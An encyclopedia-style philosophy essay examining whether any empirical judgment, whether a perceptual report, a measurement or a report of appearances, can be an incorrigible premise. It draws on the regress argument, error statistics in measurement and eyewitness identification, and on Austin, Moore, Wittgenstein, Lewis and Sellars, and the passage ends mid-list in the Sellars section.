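# Nonmonotonicity and incorrigibility: whether any empirical judgment can be an unrevisable premise

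## What would make a judgment an unrevisable premise?

An empirical judgment is one supported by experience, such as "the vase is red" or "the thermometer reads 25 degrees". People reason from such judgments, but they also withdraw them, for example when they learn that the thermometer is broken or the light was bad. Philosophers since Descartes have asked whether there are some empirical judgments that a person could take as premises and never have good reason to withdraw. Many have said yes, usually citing reports of how things seem to the speaker, and many others have said no. The dispute matters to the theory of knowledge because one old view holds that everything we know about the world rests on such premises. It matters to logicians because a reasoner who may lose any premise needs rules for what to do when that happens.

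A shopper sees a vase that looks red to her. She judges "the vase is red" and infers that it will match her red tablecloth at home. Then the shop assistant mentions that the shop has red lamps, which would make even a white vase look red. The shopper hasn't learned that the vase is some other colour, and it may well be red. But its look no longer gives her much reason to think so, or to think that it will match the tablecloth.

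An inference is a step from premises, which the reasoner takes as given, to a conclusion. Reasoning is monotonic when adding premises never removes a conclusion. Deductive logic is monotonic because if A entails C, then A and B together entail C, whatever B is. For example, "the vase is red" and "anything red matches my tablecloth" imply that the vase matches, and adding "the lamps are red" doesn't change that. Reasoning is nonmonotonic when adding information can remove a conclusion. Inferring "it is red" from "it looks red" is nonmonotonic, since the inference is decent by itself but poor once we add "the lamps are red".

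The assistant's remark undermines the step from the vase's look to its colour. This takes away the premise "the vase is red", which the tablecloth argument needed, though the logic of that argument is unaffected. An unrevisable premise would be one that could never be lost in this way.

### Four properties

Writers on this subject have used at least four properties to mark out such premises, and they often run them together.

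- A judgment is *infallible* if it cannot be false when someone sincerely makes it.
- It is *incorrigible* if no later evidence could give good reason to withdraw it.
- It is *indubitable* if the person who makes it cannot doubt it.
- It has *probability 1* if a reasoner gives it the highest probability there is, and so leaves none for its being false.

An infallible judgment can lack the other three. Billon (2014), in *Why are we certain that we exist?*, considers the thought "Descartes thinks and exists". When Descartes has this thought it cannot be false, because he must think and exist in order to have it. But he could still doubt it. Suppose he loses his memory, and a doctor he trusts tells him that Descartes is a character in a novel. He now has good reason to withdraw the judgment, and he would be foolish to give it probability 1, because he can't see that his having the thought guarantees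 its truth. Even "I exist" can be doubted in the plain psychological sense. Billon discusses psychiatric patients with severe depersonalization or Cotard syndrome, who often doubt that they think and exist and sometimes seem to believe that they don't.

The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that people can be wrong about their present thoughts and feelings but still have the final say on them. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, quotes his remark that a person "may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign". A wine drinker might misdescribe the taste in her mouth, but on Ayer's view nobody else could ever be entitled to overrule her while she honestly stood by her report. Alston similarly defines incorrigibility as the impossibility of *someone else's* showing that you are mistaken. The drinker could still correct herself, say by tasting two wines side by side, so incorrigibility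 in this sense doesn't make her report an unrevisable premise. A better candidate is the judgment that there is no demon who always gives you exactly the experiences you would have had without him. This judgment could be false, yet no experience could count against it. But that is because no experience bears on it at all, which makes it a poor record of experience.

Indubitability is the easiest of the four to have for bad reasons. Alston's example is very small children, who often cannot imagine that what their parents say is mistaken. A child may be unable to doubt that the family dog has gone to live on a farm, even if the belief is false and a neighbour has evidence against it. Alston regards this inability as a handicap, and he reserves the word "indubitable" for a stronger condition, that there could be no *grounds* for doubt. A judgment that met his condition would also be incorrigible,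 since evidence good enough to show a mistake is a ground for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) presents a dilemma for anyone who relies on the weaker condition. If the believer has good reasons for being unable to doubt, those reasons justify her belief, and the inability adds nothing. If she has none, her certainty is only a fact about her psychology.

A judgment can have probability 1 without being infallible. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability of seeing no heads in the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows. So "heads will come up at some point" has probability 1, even though an endless run of tails is possible.

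For the shopper, it matters more whether probability 1 *lasts*. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows, so whatever she knows has probability 1 on her evidence. Suppose the shop's red lamps are off, and the vase stands in daylight and is red. On Williamson's view, the shopper knows that it is red, and the probability that it is red is 1. If the assistant then mentions the red lamps but forgets to add that they are off, the shopper no longer knows that the vase is red, and the probability drops, though the vase was red throughout. Williamson accepts this result, and he doubts that any empirical proposition could be certain for all people at all times. Many other philosophers accept regularity, a principle described in Easwaran (2014), on which a rational person gives credence 1 (complete confidence) only to what is certain for her.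 By that standard, the shopper's credence should have been below 1 from the start.

The case also shows that certainty at a moment differs from certainty over time. Descartes allowed that an atheist doing geometry is certain of a simple truth while he attends to it. But he thought the atheist could come to doubt it later, when he was thinking about something else and wondered whether his mind worked properly at all. An unrevisable premise needs certainty that lasts. Of the four properties, then, incorrigibility in the strict sense is the one at issue, and the other three matter so far as they help to secure it.

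Moon's *Certainty* describes a weaker standard, proposed by Bob Beddor, on which a proposition is certain if it holds in every *relevant* alternative, and the context settles which alternatives are relevant. In an ordinary shop nobody is thinking about coloured lamps, so "the vase is red" may well count as certain. Once the shop assistant mentions the lamps, they become relevant and the judgment is no longer certain. This may be a good account of how people use the word "certain", but a judgment is not unrevisable if its certainty ends when someone raises a new possibility.

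### What philosophers have meant by "incorrigible"

The philosophical use of "corrigible" is fairly recent. Robinson (1972), in *The Concept of Incorrigibility*, traced it to a lecture that H. H. Price gave at Oxford in March 1936. The Oxford English Dictionary of 1893 listed corrigible offenders, weaknesses and necks, but no corrigible judgments.

Usage never settled. Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker, two of the authors whom Alston surveys, called a report "incorrigible" when they meant that the speaker could not be mistaken, which is infallibility. Robert Audi's *The limits of self-knowledge* has the other sense: sincere reports of one's current mental states are incorrigible if, necessarily, "no one ever has overriding reason to think them false". A third use concerns only the believer's capacities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on certainty, an incorrigible belief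 is one that its holder is incapable of giving up, and the example is a mother who cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a murder, even while doubt torments her. (Isaac Levi, to add to the trouble, calls a premise "infallible" when a reasoner merely makes no present allowance for its being false.)

Charles Raff (1966), in *Introspection and Incorrigibility*, separated three types of incorrigible statement.

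1. Necessarily, if someone sincerely makes the statement, it is true.
2. Necessarily, if someone believes the statement, it is true.
3. Necessarily, if the statement is true, the person believes it.

"I am saying something" belongs to the first type because it is true whenever I say it aloud. It does not belong to the second, because I could believe it falsely while sitting in silence. "I have at least one belief" does belong to the second, since believing it makes it true. The third type rules out ignorance rather than error. "I am in pain" would belong to it if nobody could be in pain without believing that they were, even if people sometimes mistook a tickle for a pain. Alston calls a close relative of this third property "omniscience".

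All three of Raff's types concern the link between a statement's being true and someone's asserting or believing it, and none mentions evidence. Someone could therefore make a statement of the first or second type and still, like the forgetful Descartes, find good reason to give it up. Showing that a report is incorrigible in Raff's sense is thus not enough to show that it is an unrevisable premise. That requires a further step, which the literature often omits.

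### Why anyone wanted such a premise

The main motive is an argument as old as Aristotle, which BonJour (1978) named the epistemic regress argument. It relies on the principle that a belief can give another belief only as much support as it has itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates this with an example. Suppose I tell you that Fred will die soon because he has a serious and untreatable cancer. You ask how I know about the cancer, and I admit that it is a hunch. You will conclude that I have no good reason to expect Fred's death either.

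The argument then runs as follows.

1. If one belief rests on a second, the first is justified only if the second is.
2. Trace any justified belief back through its supports, and the chain must end in a belief that needs no support from others, end in an unjustified belief, come round in a circle, or go on for ever.
3. An unjustified belief has nothing to pass on, a belief cannot earn its support from itself, and no finite person can complete an endless chain of reasoning.
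4. So if any belief is justified, some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs.

The last step is conditional, so a sceptic can accept all the rest and conclude that no belief is justified. Nearly everyone else has avoided that conclusion in one of four ways.

Classical foundationalism accepts the conclusion and adds that the basic beliefs must be certain. Descartes is the usual example, and on one reading he required basic beliefs to be infallible. Few beliefs qualify beyond ones like "I exist" and "someone has beliefs". Ayer's explanation was that when a belief and the fact believed are separate states of affairs, it is hard to see any contradiction in the belief occurring without the fact.

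Modest foundationalism keeps basic beliefs but doesn't require them to be certain. The shopper's seeing the vase is enough to justify "the vase is red", as long as nothing counts against it. The version of the regress argument that BonJour quotes is no stronger than this, since it requires only that the regress end in beliefs that don't get their justification from other beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a weak foundationalism, in which basic beliefs start with a little justification of their own and need the agreement of other beliefs to supply the rest.

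Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs, rather than by a linear chain of support. The shopper's judgment is therefore supported by everything else she believes about vases, shops and eyesight. An obvious worry is that a perfectly coherent system of beliefs can be entirely false.

Infinitists deny that an endless chain of reasons is vicious. Their best-known defender, Peter Klein, argues that nobody has to run through the whole chain, so long as a further reason is available at each point. He also argues that only an infinitist can make a doubtful proposition more credible without being dogmatic. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, replies that a foundationalist can do this equally well, and can even allow infinite chains of reasons. Infinitism shares coherentism's difficulty about truth, because it's unclear why an endless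 chain of beliefs should be connected to the facts at any point.

Strictly, the regress gives no reason to demand a premise that nothing could overturn. The demand arises because the questions start up again so easily. Suppose the shopper stops at "I can see that it's red". After the assistant's remark, it is natural to ask what reason she had for thinking that the lamps were ordinary. If she needed such a reason, "the vase is red" was never a stopping point. A judgment that no finding could overturn would leave nothing further to ask. Modest foundationalists reply that she needed no view about the lamps, as long as she had no reason for suspicion. Much of the disagreement between the two kinds of foundationalist is about whether a belief that some discovery could defeat must already rest on the assumption that the discovery won't come. The modest answer seems good enough to stop the regress.

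It doesn't supply the other things people wanted from certainty, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* lists several. Descartes hoped for results in the sciences that were "stable and likely to last". Reasoners whose premises are certain also don't have to track accumulating error, whereas twenty independent premises that are each 95 percent likely have only about a 36 percent chance of all being true. And someone with a premise that no evidence could defeat may dismiss any apparent counterevidence as misleading without looking into it.

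Truths of logic and mathematics might seem to meet these requirements already, though whether they are open to revision is a separate dispute. But nobody can work out from logic alone what colour a vase is, so a classical foundationalist who wants to account for knowledge of the world also needs premises drawn from experience. These premises must be both secure and informative. The two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because the more informative a judgment about the vase is, the more ways a later finding could count against it.

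The boundary between the two sorts of statement may move. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) quotes at length from notes in which Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some empirical propositions to a river-bed. They have hardened, and other propositions flow along the channel they make, but the bed can shift and what was hard can become fluid again. One of his examples of what people in his day could take as beyond question was that nobody had ever been on the moon, but the first landing came in 1969, eighteen years after he died.

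## Can a report of what we see or measure be beyond correction?

When the shopper says "the vase is red", she commits herself to things she hasn't checked, such as that the vase will look red in daylight, that other people with normal eyesight will call it red, and that it will match her tablecloth. Ayer, in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940), thought that such consequences never run out, so no number of observations could conclusively verify a statement about a material object. This gives an argument from error against incorrigible reports of what we see.

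1. A report about an object outside us has consequences for experiences that the speaker hasn't had yet.
2. However many of these she checks, others remain, and they could turn out otherwise than she expects.
3. If enough of them did, she would have good reason to withdraw the report.
4. So no report about an object outside us is incorrigible.

A report can be open to correction even when it is probably true and the shopper has no reason to doubt it now. Suppose she is 99 percent confident that the vase is red. She then carries it to the window, where it looks white. A vase that isn't red is 1,000 times more likely to look white there than a red one is. Her odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of red to about 10 to 1 against. She had no reason to expect this before she walked to the window, and her confidence was reasonable then.

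Measurements are exposed in the same way. Someone who reads a thermometer and reports that the water is at 25 degrees relies on the thermometer working properly. She could instead report only that the thermometer reads 25. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, describe how metrologists (scientists who study measurement itself) distinguish the *indication*, such as the reading on a dial, from the *outcome*, which is the scientist's estimate of the quantity. Reporting only the indication removes some risks, but it is still a claim about an object, the thermometer, and people misread scales. A report such as "it looks red to me" avoids this argument because it makes no claim about any object.

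This argument is narrower than W. V. Quine's claim that any statement can be revised. It also concerns only what could happen, and a possibility that never came about would be easy to ignore.

### How often careful measurements disagree

Measurements are useful for studying corrections because scientists state in advance how large they expect their errors to be. A result of 10.0 ± 0.3 usually means that the standard uncertainty is 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value should lie within 0.3 of the result about 68 percent of the time.

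Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, checked how well such statements hold up using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The data came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics, and comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same thing. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, dividing their difference by their combined uncertainty. If one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.3 and another 11.0 ± 0.4, the combined uncertainty is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the results are 2 standard uncertainties apart.

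| Chance that two results differ by more than | 2 standard uncertainties | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medical trials | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 23% | 12% |

When two results are 5 standard uncertainties apart, at least one of them almost certainly has a larger error than its author allowed for. The interlaboratory comparisons do worst, and they are also the clearest test, because the laboratories don't know the right answer or each other's results and so can't drift towards agreement. Of these data, 93 percent were less than 16 years old when Bailey wrote.

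Some of the mistakes were very large, as when one laboratory measured the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units and the true value was about 31. Others were subtle. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. At the LEP particle collider near Geneva, electric current from local trains leaked through the machine and changed its magnetic field, which nobody had considered.

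An obvious remedy is to state wider margins, since a vague enough report can hardly be wrong. Nobody expects to learn that light travels at less than 200,000 km/s, for example. But large errors are so common that the margins would have to be much wider. With a bell curve, 1.96 standard uncertainties cover 95 percent of the differences between results. Bailey's medical data needed 3.5 to cover the same share, and his interlaboratory data needed 9. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis 2018) describes a long dispute about whether uncertainties should favour safety or precision. The physicists who recommend values for the constants of nature chose precision, because narrow margins make errors show up. This policy therefore explains some of the disagreement, but it can hardly explain a rate of 12 percent where the bell curve predicts less than one in a million.

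Very large disagreements were far rarer when Bailey looked only at six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. But the same laboratories did no better than others at chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. Even for the best scientists making well-understood measurements, he estimates that about 1 result in 1,000 will be off by more than 5 standard uncertainties.

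Before Bailey's study, Youden complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that the difference between two laboratories' values was almost always a large multiple of the stated error. He thought the stated errors had no more to do with the real ones than the neatness of the laboratory did. The best-known earlier study is Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986). They used a "surprise index", which Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, define as the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. The index should be about 2 percent. Henrion and Fischhoff found that it was 7 percent for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven smaller sets of measurements it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14.

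They found one exception. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes measurements of the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The experimenters expected the ratio to be 1, and their results clustered so tightly around 1 that, given the stated errors, the odds against it were 200 to 1. The stated errors were a poor guide here too, because the experimenters seem to have steered towards the answer they expected.

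Newer measurements have the same trouble. López-Corredoira (2024), in *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars*, examined 163 published values of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. He found that 11.7 percent lay more than 3 standard deviations from the average, when only 0.27 percent were expected to. He thinks this explains away the current dispute about the constant, though many cosmologists would disagree. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, repeated an earlier measurement of the strength of gravity, using the same apparatus with a few modifications. Their result was more than 2 parts in 10,000 lower, though they put their uncertainty at about 3 parts in 100,000.

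A defender of incorrigible reports could fairly say that two conflicting measurements don't amount to a correction, because nobody may know which to withdraw. Henry Kyburg developed a theory of error to handle such conflicts. But in some cases we know which measurement was wrong and why.

### The speed of light, 1935 to 1941

In 1876 the French physicist Marie Alfred Cornu reported the speed of light as 300,400 ± 300 km/s. His report ran to some 300 pages, and Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, count 75 of them on sources of error in the method alone. The value today is 299,792.458 km/s, so Cornu's figure was off by about twice his margin of error.

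In 1935 Francis Pease and Fred Pearson published the result of an experiment that Albert Michelson had begun before he died. They had sent light to and from a rotating mirror and collected almost 3,000 observations in two years. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) describes what followed.

| Measurement | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
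| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 |

Anderson and Hüttel used a different method from Michelson's. They turned flickering light into an electrical signal and compared beams that had travelled different distances. Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who reviewed the constants of nature for other physicists, took the agreement between methods as a good sign. Bokulich and Bocchi quote his hope that the value had "at last settled down".

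Birge's recommended value for the speed of light was about 17 km/s too low. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that the official value gave them the wrong distances, and that a higher one mostly fixed the error. Louis Essen measured 299,793 ± 9 km/s in 1947. In 1949 Carl Aslakson, who was surveying land by radar, got 299,792.4 ± 2.4 km/s after he failed to find another explanation for a mismatch with ground surveys. The new values lay about 4 standard deviations from Birge's recommendation.

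Birge later tried to work out what had happened. The eight results behind his average agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He concluded, crediting a conversation with his colleague Ernest Lawrence, that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for errors until he gets close to it, and then stops. Birge had also contributed to the problem himself, because he calculated the ± 6 on the 1935 result using only the spread of the observations he had classed as good. Isaac notes that the spread of all the observations was ± 13.3, which would have put today's value only 1.3 standard deviations from the 1935 result.

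In 1941 a physicist had about as much reason to rely on 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light as anyone ever has to rely on a measurement. Several people had found it by different methods, an expert had checked their work, and there was no serious evidence against it. The value was still wrong, and the reason to revise it turned up a few years later. So a report can be wrong even when no one has any present reason to revise it.

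### Witnesses

People seldom attach a margin of error to what they see, so their mistakes are harder to count. Police lineups allow a count because they put one suspect among several "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks a filler has certainly made a mistake. Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020), in *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, pooled field studies covering more than 6,000 attempts by real witnesses to identify a culprit. About 41 percent picked the suspect, 24 percent picked a filler, and the rest picked nobody. Of the witnesses who picked someone, more than a third picked an innocent filler.

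Jennifer Thompson, who was raped in North Carolina in 1984, had studied her attacker's face so that she could identify him. She picked out Ronald Cotton and was sure he was the man. In 1987 she saw the real attacker, Bobby Poole, in a courtroom and did not recognise him. DNA tests cleared Cotton in 1995, after he had spent more than ten years in prison, and Thompson withdrew her identification.

Lineups test memory as well as sight, so the filler rate overstates how often people misperceive what is in front of them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, removed the need for memory by having Australian passport officers compare a photograph with a person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. Unfamiliar faces are hard to match, though, so we should not assume that the shopper misjudges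 vases as often.

### Austin's pig

The evidence so far shows that many careful reports are wrong, but it does not follow that every report could be. J. L. Austin pressed this point against Ayer in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). If I see hoofprints and buckets of pig food outside a sty, I have evidence that a pig lives there. When the animal walks out and stands in front of me, I am no longer collecting evidence, because I can just see that it is a pig. Austin thinks that if I watch it for some time in good light, and perhaps prod it, "That's a pig" is incorrigible, since "nothing could be produced that would show that I had made a mistake".

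Austin therefore rejects the claim that something always remains to be checked. In his earlier paper *Other Minds* (1946), he asks what we should say if a goldfinch, having passed every reasonable test, later exploded or quoted Virginia Woolf. He answers that we wouldn't say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch; we wouldn't know what to say. "That's a goldfinch" doesn't predict that the bird will never do anything outrageous, so such behavior doesn't automatically count against the statement. He also holds that "you might be mistaken" is a fair challenge only if there is a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in that case. The general fact that people make mistakes isn't such a reason.

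This last point seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who uses the argument from error to show that we never know what is in front of us. But to show that a report can be corrected, we need only one possible finding that would give good reason to withdraw it, and there are more ordinary examples than an exploding bird. Visitors to Arizona often mistake peccaries for wild pigs. Peccaries have snouts and bristles, and they grunt, but they belong to a different family. A visitor could watch one at close range for an hour, even prod it, say "That's a pig", and then learn from a zoologist that it isn't one.

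Austin could reply that the circumstances weren't right, because the visitor didn't know about peccaries. But the visitor couldn't tell this from where he stood. If the circumstances count as right only when nothing like this remains to be discovered, then Austin is claiming little more than that nobody can show a mistake where there was none. That is true, but it doesn't help a reasoner identify the premises she will never have to give up.

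Even a true judgment can be open to revision. The shopper gave one up when she heard about lamps that were in fact off, and the visitor could do the same if a reputable zoologist told him falsely that a real pig was a peccary. The zoologist wouldn't have shown that the visitor was mistaken, but he would have given him good reason to withdraw what he said. Austin's claim is about being shown to be mistaken, whereas an unrevisable premise would have to withstand good reasons to withdraw it. He describes a settled premise, which a person may use without currently allowing for error. Ayer replied in *Has Austin Refuted the Sense-Datum Theory?* (1967) that perceptual judgments still claim more than the experiences that prompt them.

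### Moore's hands

In *Proof of an External World* (1939), G. E. Moore held up his two hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that there are things outside our minds. He admitted that he couldn't prove his premises but insisted that he knew them. In *Four Forms of Scepticism* (1959), he wrote that a sceptic who argues that Moore doesn't know he is holding a pencil must use some philosophical premises, and that he was more certain he was holding the pencil than he was of any of those premises.

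Moore's comparison is a strong reply to the sceptic. When an argument leads from plausible philosophy to the conclusion that nobody knows whether they have hands, we can reasonably suspect the philosophy. But Moore ranks "this is a pencil" above philosophical premises without comparing it to later observations. If he had tried to write with the pencil and found it was a stick of liquorice, he would presumably have taken back his claim.

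Moore's second argument, in his 1941 lecture *Certainty*, is that a speaker can know a statement to be true even though it could have been false. He was standing up and knew it, though he could have been sitting down. So it is a mistake to infer that a report isn't certain just because it could have been false. The argument from error can avoid this mistake, since it is about what later evidence could do, not whether the world could have been different. Moore could accept its conclusion and still claim to know that he has hands, as long as he doesn't assume that a person who knows something can never acquire good reason to give it up.

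### Hinges and the river-bed

Wittgenstein thought that Moore had noticed something important but described it badly. In the notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), he says that when we raise questions and test answers, we leave some propositions out of doubt, and he compares them to the hinges on which a door turns. If a person looked at his hands to check that he has two, he would be relying on his eyes, which he trusts no more than his belief that he has two hands. Likewise, if someone told me that I was wrong about my own name, I would have at least as much reason to doubt him as to doubt my name.

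Some judgments are hard to dislodge because evidence against them tends to discredit itself, not just because we happen to have no reason to doubt them. Yet this depends on the situation, and Wittgenstein usually adds a phrase like "in normal circumstances". A soldier who wakes after surgery may not know whether he has both hands until he looks. Wittgenstein also asks whether something could happen that made even the most certain things unacceptable to him, and he does not rule it out.

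Wittgenstein's river-bed can shift too. For most of history nearly everyone held fast to "the earth does not move" and judged other claims by it, and it was false. His own example of the moon is less helpful, because the landing didn't show that people in 1950 were mistaken when they said that nobody had been there. It meant only that "I've been to the moon" could no longer be dismissed without inquiry. Wittgenstein thought that the river's bank was partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, but he gave no test for telling whether a given belief belongs to the rock.

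He also remarked that people may treat the same proposition at one time as something to test by experience and at another as a rule for testing. The value of the speed of light has gone from the first role to the second. The best measurement of the early 1970s was 299,792,457.4 ± 1.1 metres per second. In 1983 metrologists fixed the speed at 299,792,458 and defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Bokulich and Bocchi quote a metrologist who explains that if the speed of light ever changed, the metre would change with it and the number would stay the same. No measurement can now correct the number, but only because it is now fixed by definition. Physicists could still redefine the metre, as they have before.

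Philosophers who have recently developed Wittgenstein's idea into hinge epistemology disagree about what hinges are. Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Angst* (2015), holds that all of a person's hinge commitments express one general commitment, that she is not radically and fundamentally mistaken. Particular ones, such as her commitment to her own name, can change as her beliefs change. He denies that they are beliefs held for reasons, so on his view she doesn't give one up by weighing evidence against it. Still, a woman who learns at forty that she was adopted, and that her birth certificate carries another name, has lost a premise she used to rely on. If such a commitment can lapse, it isn't the unrevisable premise that classical foundationalists were looking for.

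Annalisa Coliva's hinges, in *Extended Rationality* (2015), are more general and include the assumptions that there are physical objects and that our senses mostly work. On her view, nobody can treat an experience as evidence about the world without making these assumptions, and making them is part of what it is to reason about evidence. No perceptual evidence could overturn the assumption that there are physical objects, since anyone who offered such evidence would be relying on it. Coliva has the best claim to have found something that observation can't revise. For the same reason, though, observation can't support it either, and she says that these assumptions are neither justified nor unjustified, so they aren't empirical judgments. They also don't settle particular empirical questions, such as the shopper's question about the lamps.

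## Can a report of how things seem be beyond correction?

When the shop assistant mentions the red lamps, the shopper can retreat from "the vase is red" to "it looks red to me". If anything, the lamps explain why this second report is true. Augustine made the same move against the sceptics of his day. He wrote that a man who tastes something can honestly swear that it is sweet to his palate, and that "no trickery of the Greeks" can take that away from him.

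Chisholm (1964), in *The Myth of the Given*, quotes Augustine with approval but warns that words like "seems" and "looks" have several uses. "General de Gaulle seems to have been successful" is a hedged opinion about de Gaulle, which historians could refute. "It looks red" can mean that the vase looks the way red things normally look, which is partly a claim about other red things. The retreat works only if the shopper is describing just her present experience. Even "the vase looks red to me" implies that there is a vase, so Chisholm suggests the clumsy phrase "I am appeared to red", which someone dreaming of a vase could say truthfully.

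### Lewis on the given

C. I. Lewis developed the best-known theory of such reports. Connolly (1973), in *The Given and the A Priori*, explains it with Lewis's example of a pen. Lewis takes the thing in his hand as something to write with. If he were teaching geometry, he might take it as a cylinder, and someone who had never seen writing might take it as a toy. But nobody can make it look soft or cubical by thinking about it differently. Lewis called the part of experience that stays the same, however we take it, *the given*.

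In 1929 Lewis said that the given was ineffable, because anyone who describes it puts it in a category and so relates it to other experiences. This made it hard to see how the given could be a reason for believing anything. He answered in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that we can use language *expressively*. Gift (1960), in *Sense, Certainty and Signaling*, uses Lewis's example of a staircase. Someone who says "There is a flight of granite steps before me" commits himself to there being steps. Someone who says "I see what looks like a flight of granite steps" only conveys what his experience is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, Lewis thought that an expressive statement could be false only if the speaker was lying. He needed some statements like this because he believed that nothing could be even probable unless something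 was certain.

In Gift's reconstruction, later experience can't count against an expressive statement because the statement describes one passing moment and predicts nothing. This answers the argument from error, which relied on predictions that might fail. But we also withdraw reports when we learn something about the person who made them, for example that he wasn't paying attention or that he answers differently when asked again. Susan Haack's lecture *C. I. Lewis* (1985) mentions eye tests in which a patient tells the optician how things look. Opticians routinely repeat these tests in case the patient has made a mistake.

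Lewis also claimed certainty only for the present moment. He thought a memory of how things looked, even a moment ago, has some credibility but can be wrong. Moritz Schlick, a founder of the Vienna Circle, similarly thought that reports of present experience lose their certainty once someone writes them down. By the time the shopper gets home to her tablecloth, her premise is "the vase looked red to me", and she could have misremembered. So Lewis could establish at most that nobody has reason to withdraw an appearance report while the experience lasts.

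### Magenta

Austin thought that even a report of how things seem could be corrected. In *Sense and Sensibilia* he imagines saying that he seems to be seeing something magenta. He might be wrong because he meant to say "vermilion", because he didn't quite know which shade magenta is, or because he hadn't looked at the colour properly. In the last case he might come to see that the colour before him wasn't magenta.

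Hans Reichenbach and Nelson Goodman criticised Lewis along similar lines in a symposium published in 1952. Reichenbach had already argued that calling something white means comparing it with things one has seen before, which relies on memory. Goodman held that appearance reports start with some initial credibility but can lose it if they clash with other statements. Suppose the shopper looks at three paint cards and says that A looks exactly the same shade as B, that B looks exactly the same shade as C, and that A looks different from C. If "looks the same shade" means that two experienced colours are identical, at least one of these reports is false. She might say that she only meant she noticed no difference, or that B looks slightly different beside A than beside C. But then she is reconsidering her description in light of her other reports, which Lewis thought she would never need to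 do.

Chisholm replies that we need comparisons to *tell other people* how something looks, but not to judge how it looks. We can explain "white thing" as "thing with the colour of things that ordinarily appear white". If "appear white" in turn meant "appear the way white things normally do", the explanation would be circular. So "appears white" must have a use that involves no comparison. He also separates a person's belief from his choice of words. For example, a Frenchman with shaky English might say there are apples in the basket when he means potatoes. Teaching him the word "apple" corrects his English but not his belief about the basket.

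This answers Austin's cases of the slip and of uncertainty about the word, but not his case of the careless look. People can misclassify a colour in thought as well as in speech. The shopper might judge that the vase looks magenta, look harder, and decide that it had looked crimson all along. Sometimes the way the vase looks to the shopper will have changed, but there is no reason to insist that it always has.

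### Armstrong's argument

The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong gave a general reason to expect mistakes like this. He compared introspection to a device that scans other parts of the mind. He argued that a mental state is distinct from the belief that one is in it so, as Barz summarises the argument, either could occur without the other. On this view, I could believe that I was in pain when I wasn't.

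Langtry (1970), in *Perception and corrigibility*, points out that this doesn't follow. John and John's father are two people, but if John's father exists at some time, John exists at some time too. The same man could have been childless, but then he wouldn't have been John's father. Langtry was writing about knowledge of the external world, but a defender of infallible reports can use the same point. Perhaps my brain could have been in the same state without any pain, but then that state wouldn't have been a belief that I was in pain.

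According to *Introspection and Distinctness*, Sydney Shoemaker rejected the premise that introspective beliefs are distinct from the states they are about. On this kind of theory, if a person has the concept of pain, being ready to believe she is in pain is part of being in pain.

Armstrong therefore hasn't proved that appearance reports are fallible, but his opponents still need to explain why a belief about an experience can't occur without the experience. Shoemaker's theory seems better suited to explaining why we notice our pains than why we never believe we're in pain when we aren't. The review *Perplexities of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the first idea *self-intimation* and the second *infallibility*. As with Raff's third type of statement, self-intimation doesn't guarantee infallibility.

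### Sellars's dilemma

Wilfrid Sellars, who attended Lewis's course on the theory of knowledge at Harvard in 1937–38, later made the phrase "the myth of the given" famous. His *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) distinguishes sensing a particular thing, such as a patch of red, from knowing a fact, such as that the patch is red. A newborn baby can presumably sense red, but it has no concept of red and so doesn't know that anything is red. Sellars thought many empiricists were drawn to three claims that can't all be true.

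1. Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn to sense red.
3. Everybody has to learn how to know that something is red.

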